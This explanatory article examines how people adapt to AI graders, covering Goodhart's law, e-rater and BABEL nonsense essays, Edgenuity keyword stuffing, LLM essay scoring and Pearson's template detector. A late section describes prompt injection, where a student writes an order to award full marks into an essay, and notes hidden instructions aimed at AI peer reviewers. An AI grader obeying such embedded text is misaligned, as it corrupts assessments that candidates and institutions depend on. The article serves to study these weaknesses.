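# How people adapt when an AI grades their work

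## Scores, targets and gaming

An AI grader is software that assigns a score or a verdict to a person's work. The early ones were statistical essay scorers, and the newest are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Organisations now use AI graders to assess school essays, customer phone calls, moderation decisions, job applications and research papers. Once a mark, a bonus or a job depends on the score, people find out what raises it and change how they work, which sometimes improves the work and sometimes raises only the score.

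In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, Lazare Simmons, got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. The mark came back less than a second after he submitted his answers, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, so his mother Dana, a history professor at the University of California, realised that no teacher had read them. She worked out by trial and error what raised the mark, and Lazare began adding a string of loose words to his answers. For a question about the advantage Constantinople's location had given the Byzantine empire, he added wealth, caravan, ship, India, China and Middle East, as Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* recounts. His marks rose to 100%. The Independent quoted a tweet in which his mother said he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a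 thing". Other pupils found that they could get full marks by copying the question into the answer box.

The school's target, or what it wanted from the homework, was presumably some understanding of why the city's position mattered. The software seems to have checked for expected keywords as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the target. Gaming is changing one's work so that the score rises without the work serving the target any better, whereas improvement raises the score by serving the target better. If Lazare had gone back to the lesson and written three good sentences about trade between Asia and the Mediterranean, he would probably have used several of the same keywords.

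So the score alone cannot separate the two. That requires checking the target another way, with a test of what the pupil knows or a reader who marks the essay without seeing the machine's score. Nobody seems to have given Lazare such a test. He usually took his keywords from the article or video behind the question, and he may have remembered some of it. His marks did jump, but the claim that he wasn't learning is his mother's judgement, though a plausible one. Many accounts of gaming similarly combine a measured change in the score with an inferred loss of quality.

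Some adaptations are hard to classify even with full information. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that writers have begun to change their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because of AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and that some add mistakes on purpose. A human author who roughens a polished paragraph to get past a detector deceives nobody about who wrote it and, if anything, makes the detector's verdict more accurate. But the prose gets worse, which is a loss to whoever asked for good prose.

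### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The usual name for this trouble comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 economists at the Bank of England were estimating equations that related the amount of money people and firms hold to incomes and interest rates. One of them concluded that such equations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", a finding that Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, soon had to re-examine. The Bank had lifted its direct controls on lending, partly on the strength of this work, and within a couple of years the equation for the broad money supply had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who had helped to estimate it, turned the experience into a half-joking footnote for a 1975 conference: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The version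 most people know is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, which FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* connects with examination performance: a measure stops being a good one once it "becomes a target". (Strathern's "target" is a number to hit, whereas the target of a piece of work, in the sense used here, is the thing the number stands in for.)

Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is the related claim that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently and that Campbell noticed it first.

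Campbell's and Goodhart's observations differ in a way that matters for scored work. Campbell was concerned with corruption, but the regularity Goodhart studied broke down without anyone trying to fool the Bank. Commercial banks competed for deposits by paying more interest, and people held more money than the equation predicted. A measure can therefore fail whether or not anyone cheats, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

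Regressional Goodhart occurs even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the score. If a score is true quality plus random error, an employer who picks the highest scores selects for both good work and lucky errors. If quality and error are also independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an essay that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average, and the rest is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayesian statistics give the right amount to discount the score. Both claims can be true, because the discount corrects the employer's expectations about the top essays as a group but doesn't identify which ones were lucky.

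In extremal Goodhart, people chasing high scores produce work outside the range where anyone had checked the score. For example, a grader built on essays of 200 to 600 words, among which the longer ones were better, may extend the same straight line to an essay of 3,000 words, where the relationship between length and quality has flattened or reversed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a rule that was always too simple, and whose error only shows at the extremes, from a real change in how the world works beyond some point. Either way, the failure can be sudden, which makes it harder to anticipate than the steady effect of luck. Lazare's keyword lists are partly an example of this. Few pupils answering in good faith end with six unconnected nouns, so a rule that worked on ordinary answers had probably never been tested on an answer like that.

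Causal Goodhart can occur well inside the normal range. Length and quality may go together because having something to say produces both. If so, adding words does not give the writer more to say. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models optimised against a learned grader, uses the length of answers as its example, but the same logic applies to a columnist whose editor has asked for another 200 words. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who coaches pupils in general test-taking skill. Before the coaching, scores on two different tests were correlated, partly because some pupils had that skill and others lacked it. Afterwards, pupils differ less in that skill, so each test predicts the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, and may even be better off, but their scores carry less information.

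Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. In scored work, the second party is the person being scored. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who wanted a higher performance rating was caught giving students in a geography class answers to questions on a statewide test. "I wanted to game it," Lazare said of Edgenuity. People who game a score can deliberately cause any of the other three failures, for example by pushing a feature to an extreme or finding one that changes the score without affecting the target.

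How bad gaming gets depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. Long tails favour the harmful form. Roughly, if a grader is never off by much, work with a very high score must still have some quality, but if the grader is occasionally off by an enormous amount, the highest scores will mostly result from those errors.

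### Ten hours of a writer's time

The best-known explanation of why even a conscientious person would go along comes from economics and does not assume dishonesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start by observing that most jobs consist of several tasks, or of one task with several sides, and that employers can measure some sides better than others. Pay for measured performance makes people work harder and steers their attention towards whatever the employer measures. Their leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to put more effort into teaching, while critics expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills on the test.

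In an invented example, a writer has ten hours to spend on a piece. Each hour of real work, such as checking a fact or rebuilding an argument, adds 2 points to the score and 2 units of quality. Each hour of padding adds 3 points to the score and no quality. Moving an hour from real work to padding therefore raises the score by 1 point and lowers the quality by 2 units. The last column below shows the score if an editor reads the piece and deducts 2 points for each padded hour.

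| Real work | Padding | Quality | Score | Score after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 0 hours | 10 hours | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Without the editor, a writer who cares only about the score spends all ten hours on padding. The score rises from 20 to 30 while quality falls from 20 to zero, and anyone watching the score sees an improvement. A smaller bonus does not help, because padding still earns three points for every two from real work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor who must divide attention between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and courtesy and care, which the client cannot. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. More generally, the case for rewarding one task is weaker when the other tasks competing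 for the same hours are harder to measure.

The fixed wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide their effort as the employer asks. That seems right for many teachers and writers. Suppose the writer in the example values each unit of quality at one dollar for its own sake. Real work is then worth 2 dollars an hour to the writer before any bonus, and padding becomes the better choice only once the bonus exceeds 2 dollars a point. A writer who cares about quality might therefore keep doing real work under a small bonus but switch to padding under a large one.

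The teachers' case is also milder than the writer's in one respect, because basic skills are worth having. A teacher who drills them serves part of the target at the expense of the rest, while padding serves none of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider this worse case too, using the manipulation of accounting figures as their example. They note that where manipulation wastes resources, the employer should set incentives to balance that waste against the real work the incentives encourage.

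The other remedy is to make padding earn fewer points. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that the firms that use them often monitor quality closely as well. The editor in the table also monitors quality, through a human audit, in which a person checks work that software has scored or will score. With 2 points off for each padded hour, padding earns 1 point an hour and real work earns 2, so the writer returns to real work for all ten hours.

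Editors are expensive, so suppose this one reads only one piece in five. The average penalty, which is the chance of a check times the deduction, must outweigh padding's one-point advantage, so the deduction must exceed 5 points per padded hour. If the editor reads one piece in twenty, it must exceed 20 points. This assumes the editor can recognise padding. An editor who penalises real work just as often doesn't change the writer's best choice and only makes the writer's income less predictable. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of scoring rules for people who can change their features by spending effort or money, covers such choices in general.

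### When the scorer is software

The ten-hour example doesn't depend on who or what gives the score. A human examiner who likes long words creates the same temptation, and so does a simple word count. An AI grader may still raise some of the numbers in the example and lower others.

A supervisor who listens to five calls a month leaves most of an agent's work unscored, and a bad month may just mean that those five calls went badly. AI software can score every call, which averages out much of that luck. It may also catch agents who behave well only when they think somebody is listening, but it may take away the part of the job that agents used to do without thinking about the score.

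An AI grader can apply one fixed rule to everyone, which appeals to people who have lost marks because of an examiner's mood. But if that rule rewards padding, anyone who discovers this can rely on padding to raise their score. Human graders make this less dependable, because padding that impresses one may irritate the next. Whether people find the rule, and how often they only believe they have, needs to be checked in each workplace.

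Finding a way to game a grader takes repeated attempts, and AI grading allows many more of them. A pupil who waits a week for each mark gets a few dozen tries in a school year, while Lazare got his result in under a second. If fast feedback makes gaming possible, people who see their scores late, or never, should do less of it. They should also improve less, since people use the same feedback to improve their work.

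An automated grader also repeats its errors wherever it is used. A human examiner with a blind spot misjudges one class, but *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, published by Privacy International, reports that more than 20,000 American schools used Edgenuity, so a single tweet could show students at all of them how to game it. The advantage of a shared fault is that the company can fix it everywhere at once. Do organisations notice such faults quickly, and does the fix remove the reward for padding or only change what the padding looks like?

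Edgenuity defended its software by saying it existed "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers", who could overrule it. The education blog Curmudgucation (2020), which quoted the statement, asked what the guidance was for if it was junk. A teacher's power to overrule corresponds to the human audit in the ten-hour example, and its effect depends on how often teachers use it. If almost no teachers review a mark of 100%, word lists work as well as they would without the audit.

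## Students and automated essay graders

Edgenuity's software seems to have matched keywords, which one family discovered by trial and error. Automated graders for large exams measure much more than keywords. The best documented is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS runs the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. ETS researchers have published how e-rater works and how to fool it, so readers can compare what raises an e-rater score with what students do.

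### From essay to score

e-rater doesn't work out what an essay means. It measures features that tend to go with good writing and adds them up. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe ten of them, in the version that critics later studied most closely.

Four of the software's features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammar errors, the software flags pairs of neighbouring words that occur much less often than expected from edited English. It adds one to each error count, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Longer essays therefore appear cleaner even when there are no errors to count. Before the logarithm, an error-free essay has a rate of 0.5% if it is 200 words long and 0.2% if it is 500.

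Two features concern structure. Organisation compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. An essay loses marks for missing parts but gains none for a fourth main point. Development is the average length of the parts. The number of parts times their average length is roughly the length of the essay, so the two features together come close to a word count. According to Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, ETS researchers later found the connection so strong that they could replace both features with the word count. Perelman, who ran writing programmes at Tulane and MIT, is a persistent critic of machine scoring.

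Two more features measure how rare the essay's words are and how long they are on average. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of sample essays, grouped by the score from 1 to 6 that human raters gave them. One records which group the essay most resembles, and the other records how closely it resembles the group that scored 6. Neither depends on word order, so a writer could shuffle every word in the essay without changing either feature.

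To combine the ten, e-rater works out how many standard deviations each feature lies above or below its average (z), multiplies it by a weight (w) and adds the results:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The numbers a and b rescale the total so that machine scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. The weights can come from experts' judgement or from regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict human scores. Attali and Burstein found that organisation and development generally had the largest weights across more than 25,000 essays by school pupils, business-school applicants and learners of English. The two features that depend on the topic together had 15% of the weight. This suited ETS because it could use a single model to score every topic in an exam. It also means that a trick that works on one topic will probably work on others.

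E-rater also flags essays that are off topic, very repetitive or odd in some other way. ETS calls these flags advisories. In high-stakes exams, a flagged essay typically goes to a human reader, according to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018).

### Why long essays and long words score well

An essay's length alone predicts human scores surprisingly well. Attali and Burstein point out that a grader that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as often as the raters agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they add. The patent *Automatic essay scoring system* cites work from 1995 in which scores based on surface measures, such as the fourth root of an essay's length, had correlations as high as 0.78 with a single human rater's scores.

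Part of the reason is the exam format. Perelman compared data from several writing tests and found that length accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. In one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7%. These are different tests with different students, so the time limit may not explain the whole decline. The pattern makes sense, though, because almost anyone can fill two pages in three days, while someone who does so in 25 minutes on a question they have never considered probably writes fluently and has found something to say.

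Vocabulary is a similar proxy because people who read a lot tend to know more rare words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such a proxy to a library in a private house, whose owner is probably well read, although interior decorators also buy books by the foot.

Both are cases of causal Goodhart, like the columnist's extra 200 words. The machine learned to reward length from human scores, but a human reader will notice when the same paragraph appears for the third time.

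### Attempts to fool the engine

In an early ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software wrote essays that they believed would trick e-rater into giving a score that was too high or too low. Human readers then scored the same essays. According to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), the writers succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get a score that was too high, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to get one that was too low.

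Repetition worked especially well. Some writers repeated whole paragraphs, and others did so with a slightly different first sentence. According to a National Council of Teachers of English bibliography (NCTE, 2013), e-rater also gave its top score to essays that borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analysing it as asked. It undervalued essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. The human readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's were within one point of the readers' 65% of the time. The writers were trying to cause disagreement, so the 65% figure doesn't show how often e-rater misgraded ordinary essays. ETS later added flags for repetition.

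In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weekly meetings. Defenders of machine scoring could argue that experts might fool the engine but students could not, and Perelman wanted to test that argument with a writer less intelligent than any student. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long words. One essay includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

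The team submitted BABEL essays to an ETS practice site where e-rater scored GRE essays on the usual scale of 1 to 6. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the score and length of all 38 essays that received a score. None got less than 4. Sorted by length, they look like this:

| Words in the essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 to 889 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
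| 890 to 949 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All of these essays are equally meaningless, so length is the obvious explanation for most of the pattern, although a third of the longest essays still missed the top score. One essay of 1,071 words got no score because it exceeded the limit. The machine was the only grader on this practice site, whereas at least one trained person reads every essay in the real GRE. Three other scoring engines also gave Perelman's BABEL essays high scores.

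Smaller vocabulary changes have less effect on the score. In an experiment by Bejar and colleagues (2014), summarised by Cahill and colleagues, software replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. The e-rater score did not change for 80 to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A coached student could well replace more, though replacing a third of the words will also worry the human reader.

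Higgins and Heilman (2014) sought a general way to measure how susceptible a grader is to tricks. They used a computer to alter real short answers to exam questions by making them longer, adding words from the question, and adding general academic vocabulary. They then scored the altered answers with three open-source engines that had done best in a public competition. Cahill and colleagues report that some of these simple tricks had a significant effect, that susceptibility varied greatly between engines, and that nobody could have estimated it from an engine's design alone. An exam board therefore has to test its grader with such tricks to learn how easily it can be fooled.

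Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, ran a larger attack on five later scorers, most of them neural networks. They altered pupils' essays by 10 to 25%, for instance by inserting song lyrics, excerpts from speeches, unrelated lines from Wikipedia or plainly false statements. Human raters took off three or four points out of ten on average, while the machines took off no more than two for some changes and added up to one for others. Like Higgins and Heilman's experiment, this one measures how a trick would affect a score, not how many students use it.

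### A detector for nonsense

ETS responded to BABEL in a 2018 study. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and issued no advisories. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five exam tasks, almost the same scores on the fourth and the same scores on the fifth.

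BABEL's essays score well because e-rater's formula is a weighted sum, so the score keeps rising as the words get rarer, even beyond the normal range. BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its values on that feature do not overlap with those of real essays at all. This is an almost pure case of extremal Goodhart. The same strangeness also makes the essays easy to catch. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on e-rater's own features, and in a test on 41,260 essays it separated BABEL's from the genuine ones without error.

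Cahill and colleagues then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90. (The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the figure for one task.) Human raters had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or no score. The detector therefore did almost no harm to honest candidates, and the researchers concluded that ETS could safely add it to e-rater.

In 2020, Perelman called ETS's detector for BABEL essays "a solution in search of a problem". Students cannot run BABEL in an exam hall. He had built it to show that e-rater ignores meaning, and a detector that recognises BABEL's nonsense does not change that. He argued that the real danger is coaching, because students can learn lists of long words and practise inflating their sentences, and the detector will "almost certainly" miss essays written this way.

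There is little dispute about Perelman's first point, because Cahill and colleagues also thought a student unlikely to produce such text. Their detector flagged 90 of 434,656 essays, which supports both sides because it shows that the detector rarely flags honest writers and that there is almost nothing for it to find. The experiment did not test Perelman's second point, a prediction about milder gaming. Cahill and colleagues thought it unclear whether essays with only a little nonsense would fool the engine as well.

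The researchers also tried a more general measure of how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four tasks, it separated BABEL essays from real ones almost completely. On the fifth, which asks candidates to compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. Even a perfect version would not catch the padding that Perelman worries about, because a coached student's extra sentences are still about the topic.

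In one of the 90 flagged essays, the candidate was summarising a text about an invasive flatworm and wrote that the animal has no "characteristic predators" instead of "natural predators". The essay also calls the reading passage "the perusing section" (with a misspelling). It looks as though somebody went through a plainer version with a thesaurus. If so, the detector did catch a real attempt at fancy vocabulary, but a human rater would easily have noticed it without the detector.

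### What real students did

The Edgenuity pupils are the clearest evidence that ordinary students will work out what a grader measures in place of quality and supply it. Their trick of copying the question into the answer box is nearly the same as one Higgins and Heilman had simulated six years earlier. The case supports Perelman's general claim against anyone who thinks that gaming takes an expert, but it is weaker evidence about e-rater in an exam. The pupils had instant marks, many tries and no human reader to convince, while a GRE candidate has none of these advantages on the day.

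Coaching can replace some of that practice. On the blog TOEFL Resources, a tutor describes teaching students to memorise sentences with a gap for the topic, each followed by a general remark, so that 15 or 20% of the essay is in perfect English. The tutor also reports that ETS licensed e-rater to a Chinese test-preparation site, where students can experiment with it cheaply. This is good evidence that teachers tailor their coaching to the scoring engine, but it comes from one tutor and includes no scores.

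Coaching is also older than the software. In 1983 Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore", in that order. Human readers recognized the coaching at once. Perelman, who cites the case, expects a machine would have rewarded the pattern.

The largest body of data on real candidates comes from ETS, which found a gap in its own scores. For most groups, the average scores from e-rater and from human raters were almost identical. But for GRE candidates from mainland China, e-rater scored the issue essay, in which candidates argue a position, 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than human raters did (d = 0.60). On a bell curve, that would move a candidate from the middle to above about 73% of the group. For the TOEFL, the blog gives a gap of d = 0.25, with a smaller one for Korean candidates.

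ETS's researchers suggested coaching as a possible cause of the gap. If schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages, a human reader may mark such a passage down as slightly off topic, while e-rater scores it highly for being long, correct and well organised. The absence of a gap in Taiwan gives this explanation some support, since candidates there speak the same language but may go to different schools.

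Perelman offers another explanation, that e-rater overlooks many of the mistakes Mandarin speakers make. Mandarin has no articles, and the classroom version of e-rater found only about 40% of article errors. This does not easily explain the results for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, unless candidates there make fewer such mistakes. A later ETS study of the differences between groups, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, supports parts of both explanations. It suggested that e-rater is too lenient about language errors, overvalues long essays and occasionally undervalues content.

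The gap is well measured, but its cause has not been established. Part of it could come from human readers penalising prose that only sounds memorised. Even if memorised text is the cause, that doesn't show that anyone was trying to fool the software, because a polished paragraph learned by heart may also impress a tired human reader. Settling the question would require searching the essays for shared passages and checking whether the gap disappears without them. Memorised templates, and the software that looks for them, matter even more in exams where a machine does most of the scoring.

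How much a candidate gains from such a gap depends on how the exam combines the human and machine scores. For the GRE, ETS adopted what it calls a check score. If e-rater agrees with the human rater, the human score stands. If not, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. The TOEFL, according to the blog, averaged the human and machine scores unless they differed by at least 1.5 points. Suppose a human gives an essay 3 and e-rater gives it 4. Under the TOEFL rule, the candidate gets 3.5, half a point more than the human gave. Under the check score, the inflated machine score only leads to a second human reading.

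The check score method removes most of the reward for gaming e-rater, but it requires a human to read every essay. It is less clear whether ETS kept using it. Wendler and Bridgeman describe it as the GRE's method in 2014, but Perelman quotes a 2020 ETS web page according to which the GRE averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree.

Students also use machine scores to write better. Education Week (2017) describes a teacher who saw from a program's analysis that her eighth-graders relied too much on simple sentences. She reviewed compound and complex sentences with them, and their next essays improved. Another pupil learned from the analysis that he was repeating words, and looked for alternatives while revising. A varied vocabulary is one of the things BABEL faked, but this pupil had to find words that fitted his meaning, and a teacher was there to check whether they did.

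### Large language models as graders

A large language model can take account of what an essay argues, so the crudest nonsense should no longer pass. How well such models agree with human raters varies enormously. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared up to August 2025. The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

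κ = 1 − (sum of observed penalties) / (sum of penalties expected by chance)

The measure of agreement counts a three-point disagreement nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Its values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70, the level that ETS researchers have recommended for automated scoring. Even within one study, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed scoring guide and sample essays.

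Newer results are better. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 523 ways of instructing them on 631 German answers from economics and medical students. On 91 of 103 marking criteria, agreement among raters stayed the same or rose when the best combination of model and instructions replaced one human rater. An examiner who has to choose one combination in advance might get somewhat worse results, and Baumartz and colleagues still recommend checking against human ratings.

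None of those students was writing for a language model, because the answers and human ratings came from an earlier assessment. e-rater also agreed well with human raters on ordinary essays, but ETS could learn little from that about how it would score BABEL essays. High agreement on honest work makes an organisation willing to rely on a grader, but the work may change once the organisation does so.

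The evidence on old tricks such as padding is patchier. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reviews research in which padding still raised scores after the field moved to transformers, the type of neural network that large language models use. One of the five scorers that Singla and colleagues attacked used BERT, an early transformer. But researchers had trained those systems on essays with human marks, from which the systems could learn the usual link between length and quality. A chatbot that follows a written marking guide may behave differently. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) points out that vocabulary measures are still easy to inflate with surplus synonyms and technical terms.

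The same paper describes prompt injection, a weakness that e-rater did not have. Language models take their instructions as text, and an essay is also text, so a student can write instructions to the grader into the essay. In the paper's simplest example, a model has to label a sentence as positive or negative, but the sentence ends with a request for a haiku, and models often write the haiku. An essay could contain an order to award full marks, much as some researchers have hidden instructions for AI peer reviewers in their papers. A student can try this without writing well or knowing which features the grader values. But it is easy to recognise as cheating, whereas a long essay full of rare words may be honest.

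Students may now also have to think about AI-text detectors, which can encourage the opposite kind of writing. e-rater takes off marks for errors and rewards unusual words, while the writers in Pal's report add errors on purpose to avoid being flagged. An honest student who expects both kinds of software has to choose which one to write for, and a teacher who later finds clumsy sentences in the essay can't tell whether the student's English is weak or the student was trying to avoid being flagged.

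Pal's report shows that some writers do this, but not how common the habit is among students or how much worse their essays become. For a fair test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen group of students that a detector will check their essays, then have readers mark everyone's work without knowing who had been warned.

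## Memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English

ETS could only suggest that memorised passages led e-rater to overrate some essays. Pearson, the education company that runs a rival exam called the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), has searched candidates' answers for such passages, given zeros to heavy users and observed what people did next. Software has done most of the PTE's scoring since the exam began in 2009.

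Candidates spend about two hours at a computer and receive an overall score and separate scores for listening, reading, speaking and writing, each from 10 to 90. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* gives typical minimums of 51 to 60 for an undergraduate degree and 57 to 67 for a postgraduate one. Hughes and Clesham (2025) found in *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic* that about half of candidates take the test to migrate. Until August 2025, the Australian visa level called Proficient required 65 in every skill, according to Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*, so an applicant with 90 in three skills and 64 in writing did not reach that level.

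To train the software, human raters score answers to every speaking and writing question. The essay scorer uses latent semantic analysis, a method that uses large collections of text to work out which words and passages are close in meaning. A separate program recognises the words in a recorded answer and estimates how a human would rate its pronunciation and fluency.

Padding is less useful here than it was against e-rater. An essay gets full marks for length only if it has 200 to 300 words, and it gets zero for everything if it has more than 380 words or is on the wrong topic. A weak writer therefore needs about 250 words of correct, impressive English that appear to answer a question they haven't seen in advance. The exam has only one essay, but it makes up about 31% of the writing score, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. A task called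 Describe Image has the same weight in the speaking score.

### One text for many questions

Memorising a whole essay works only if the right question comes up, and Pearson draws its questions from a large pool. A template avoids this problem because it is a memorised text with gaps for words from the question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) includes one found through a web search. It opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap for the topic. It then describes benefits "in various fields" and concludes that they "are indeed too great to ignore".

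The fixed text has about 225 words and only four gaps, so it earns full marks for length even with a single word in each gap. A candidate asked about public libraries can write that they contribute to literacy, and one asked about nuclear power can write that it contributes to energy security. The other sentences fit almost any topic that has a benefit. They also contain the rare words, linking phrases and varied sentence structures that graders tend to reward, although this template has a few grammar mistakes ("such an essential attributes").

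Speaking templates are cruder. In Describe Image, candidates look at a chart or picture for 25 seconds and then talk about it for 40. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) quotes a template in which the speaker admires "a beautiful picture in front of me" and then lists colours and numbers. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers beforehand, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham say such answers do not score particularly well.

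Pearson's original relevance check caught the simplest templates. Later templates were harder to spot because a generic essay can seem relevant to its topic when read on its own. Such essays misled expert human raters as well as the software.

Some coached tricks may not work at all and may even lower candidates' scores. Hughes and Clesham describe candidates who speak unnaturally fast, talk like robots or imitate a British accent because somebody told them the software prefers it. Others repeat only part of a sentence they should repeat in full, to leave less room for mistakes. Most of these candidates probably think they are following good advice, which is one reason Hughes and Clesham speak of gaming rather than cheating.

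### How the detector works

Pearson began using template detectors for essays and two speaking tasks in 2022. The essay detector that Samant and colleagues describe starts with a list of known templates, which they cut into shorter pieces because candidates often combine parts of several. The software moves a window of a few words along the essay and compares each stretch with the pieces on the list and with the wording of the question. It allows for small differences by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other (the Levenshtein distance), so changing a word here and there may not hide a match.

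The software treats words that match neither a template nor the question as the candidate's own. If 190 words of a 250-word essay match a template and another 20 match the question, 40 words remain, or 16% of the essay. The detector calculates the number and percentage of words outside the templates, outside the question and outside both.

The program then classifies the essay with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the six figures to reach a vote, and the program combines the votes into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate gets zero for the answer.

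Samant and colleagues used a separate list of templates because they expected a language model trained to recognise templated essays directly to learn the templates in its training data and miss others. Pearson can also add a new template to the list without retraining the classifier.

### What the error rates mean for a candidate

Experts labelled 319 essays as having no, low or high template use. Samant and colleagues trained the classifier on 213 of them to separate high use from the rest, and tested it on the other 106:

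| Experts' label | Essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High template use | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Low or none | 51 | 0 | 51 |

The second row matters most to an honest candidate, because a mistaken flag means losing every mark for the essay. The detector wrongly flagged none of the 51 essays in that row, so its precision, the share of flagged essays that the experts had also labelled high, was 100%. But 51 essays is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such essays would still make no mistakes on 51 of them about 7% of the time.

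Hughes and Clesham report a larger check on 2,000 randomly chosen essays. Two human raters, who could not see the detector's results, agreed with each other on 1,530 of them. The detector had flagged 16 essays that both raters had cleared, about 1% of the 1,530. Pearson reviewed the 16, found a lot of text from known templates in each, and concluded that the detector was right. This is plausible, because a rater may not know every template on the list. However, the reviewers knew the detector's results, and the check leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which probably include most of the difficult cases. In a similar check of 1,000 spoken answers, the raters agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none that both had cleared.

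The detector caught 58.2% of heavy template users (its recall), but the risk was not the same for each user. Some of the essays it missed contained less templated text than those it caught, and others used templates that were not on the list. Someone who copies a popular template is therefore probably much more likely to be caught than someone who uses a new one.

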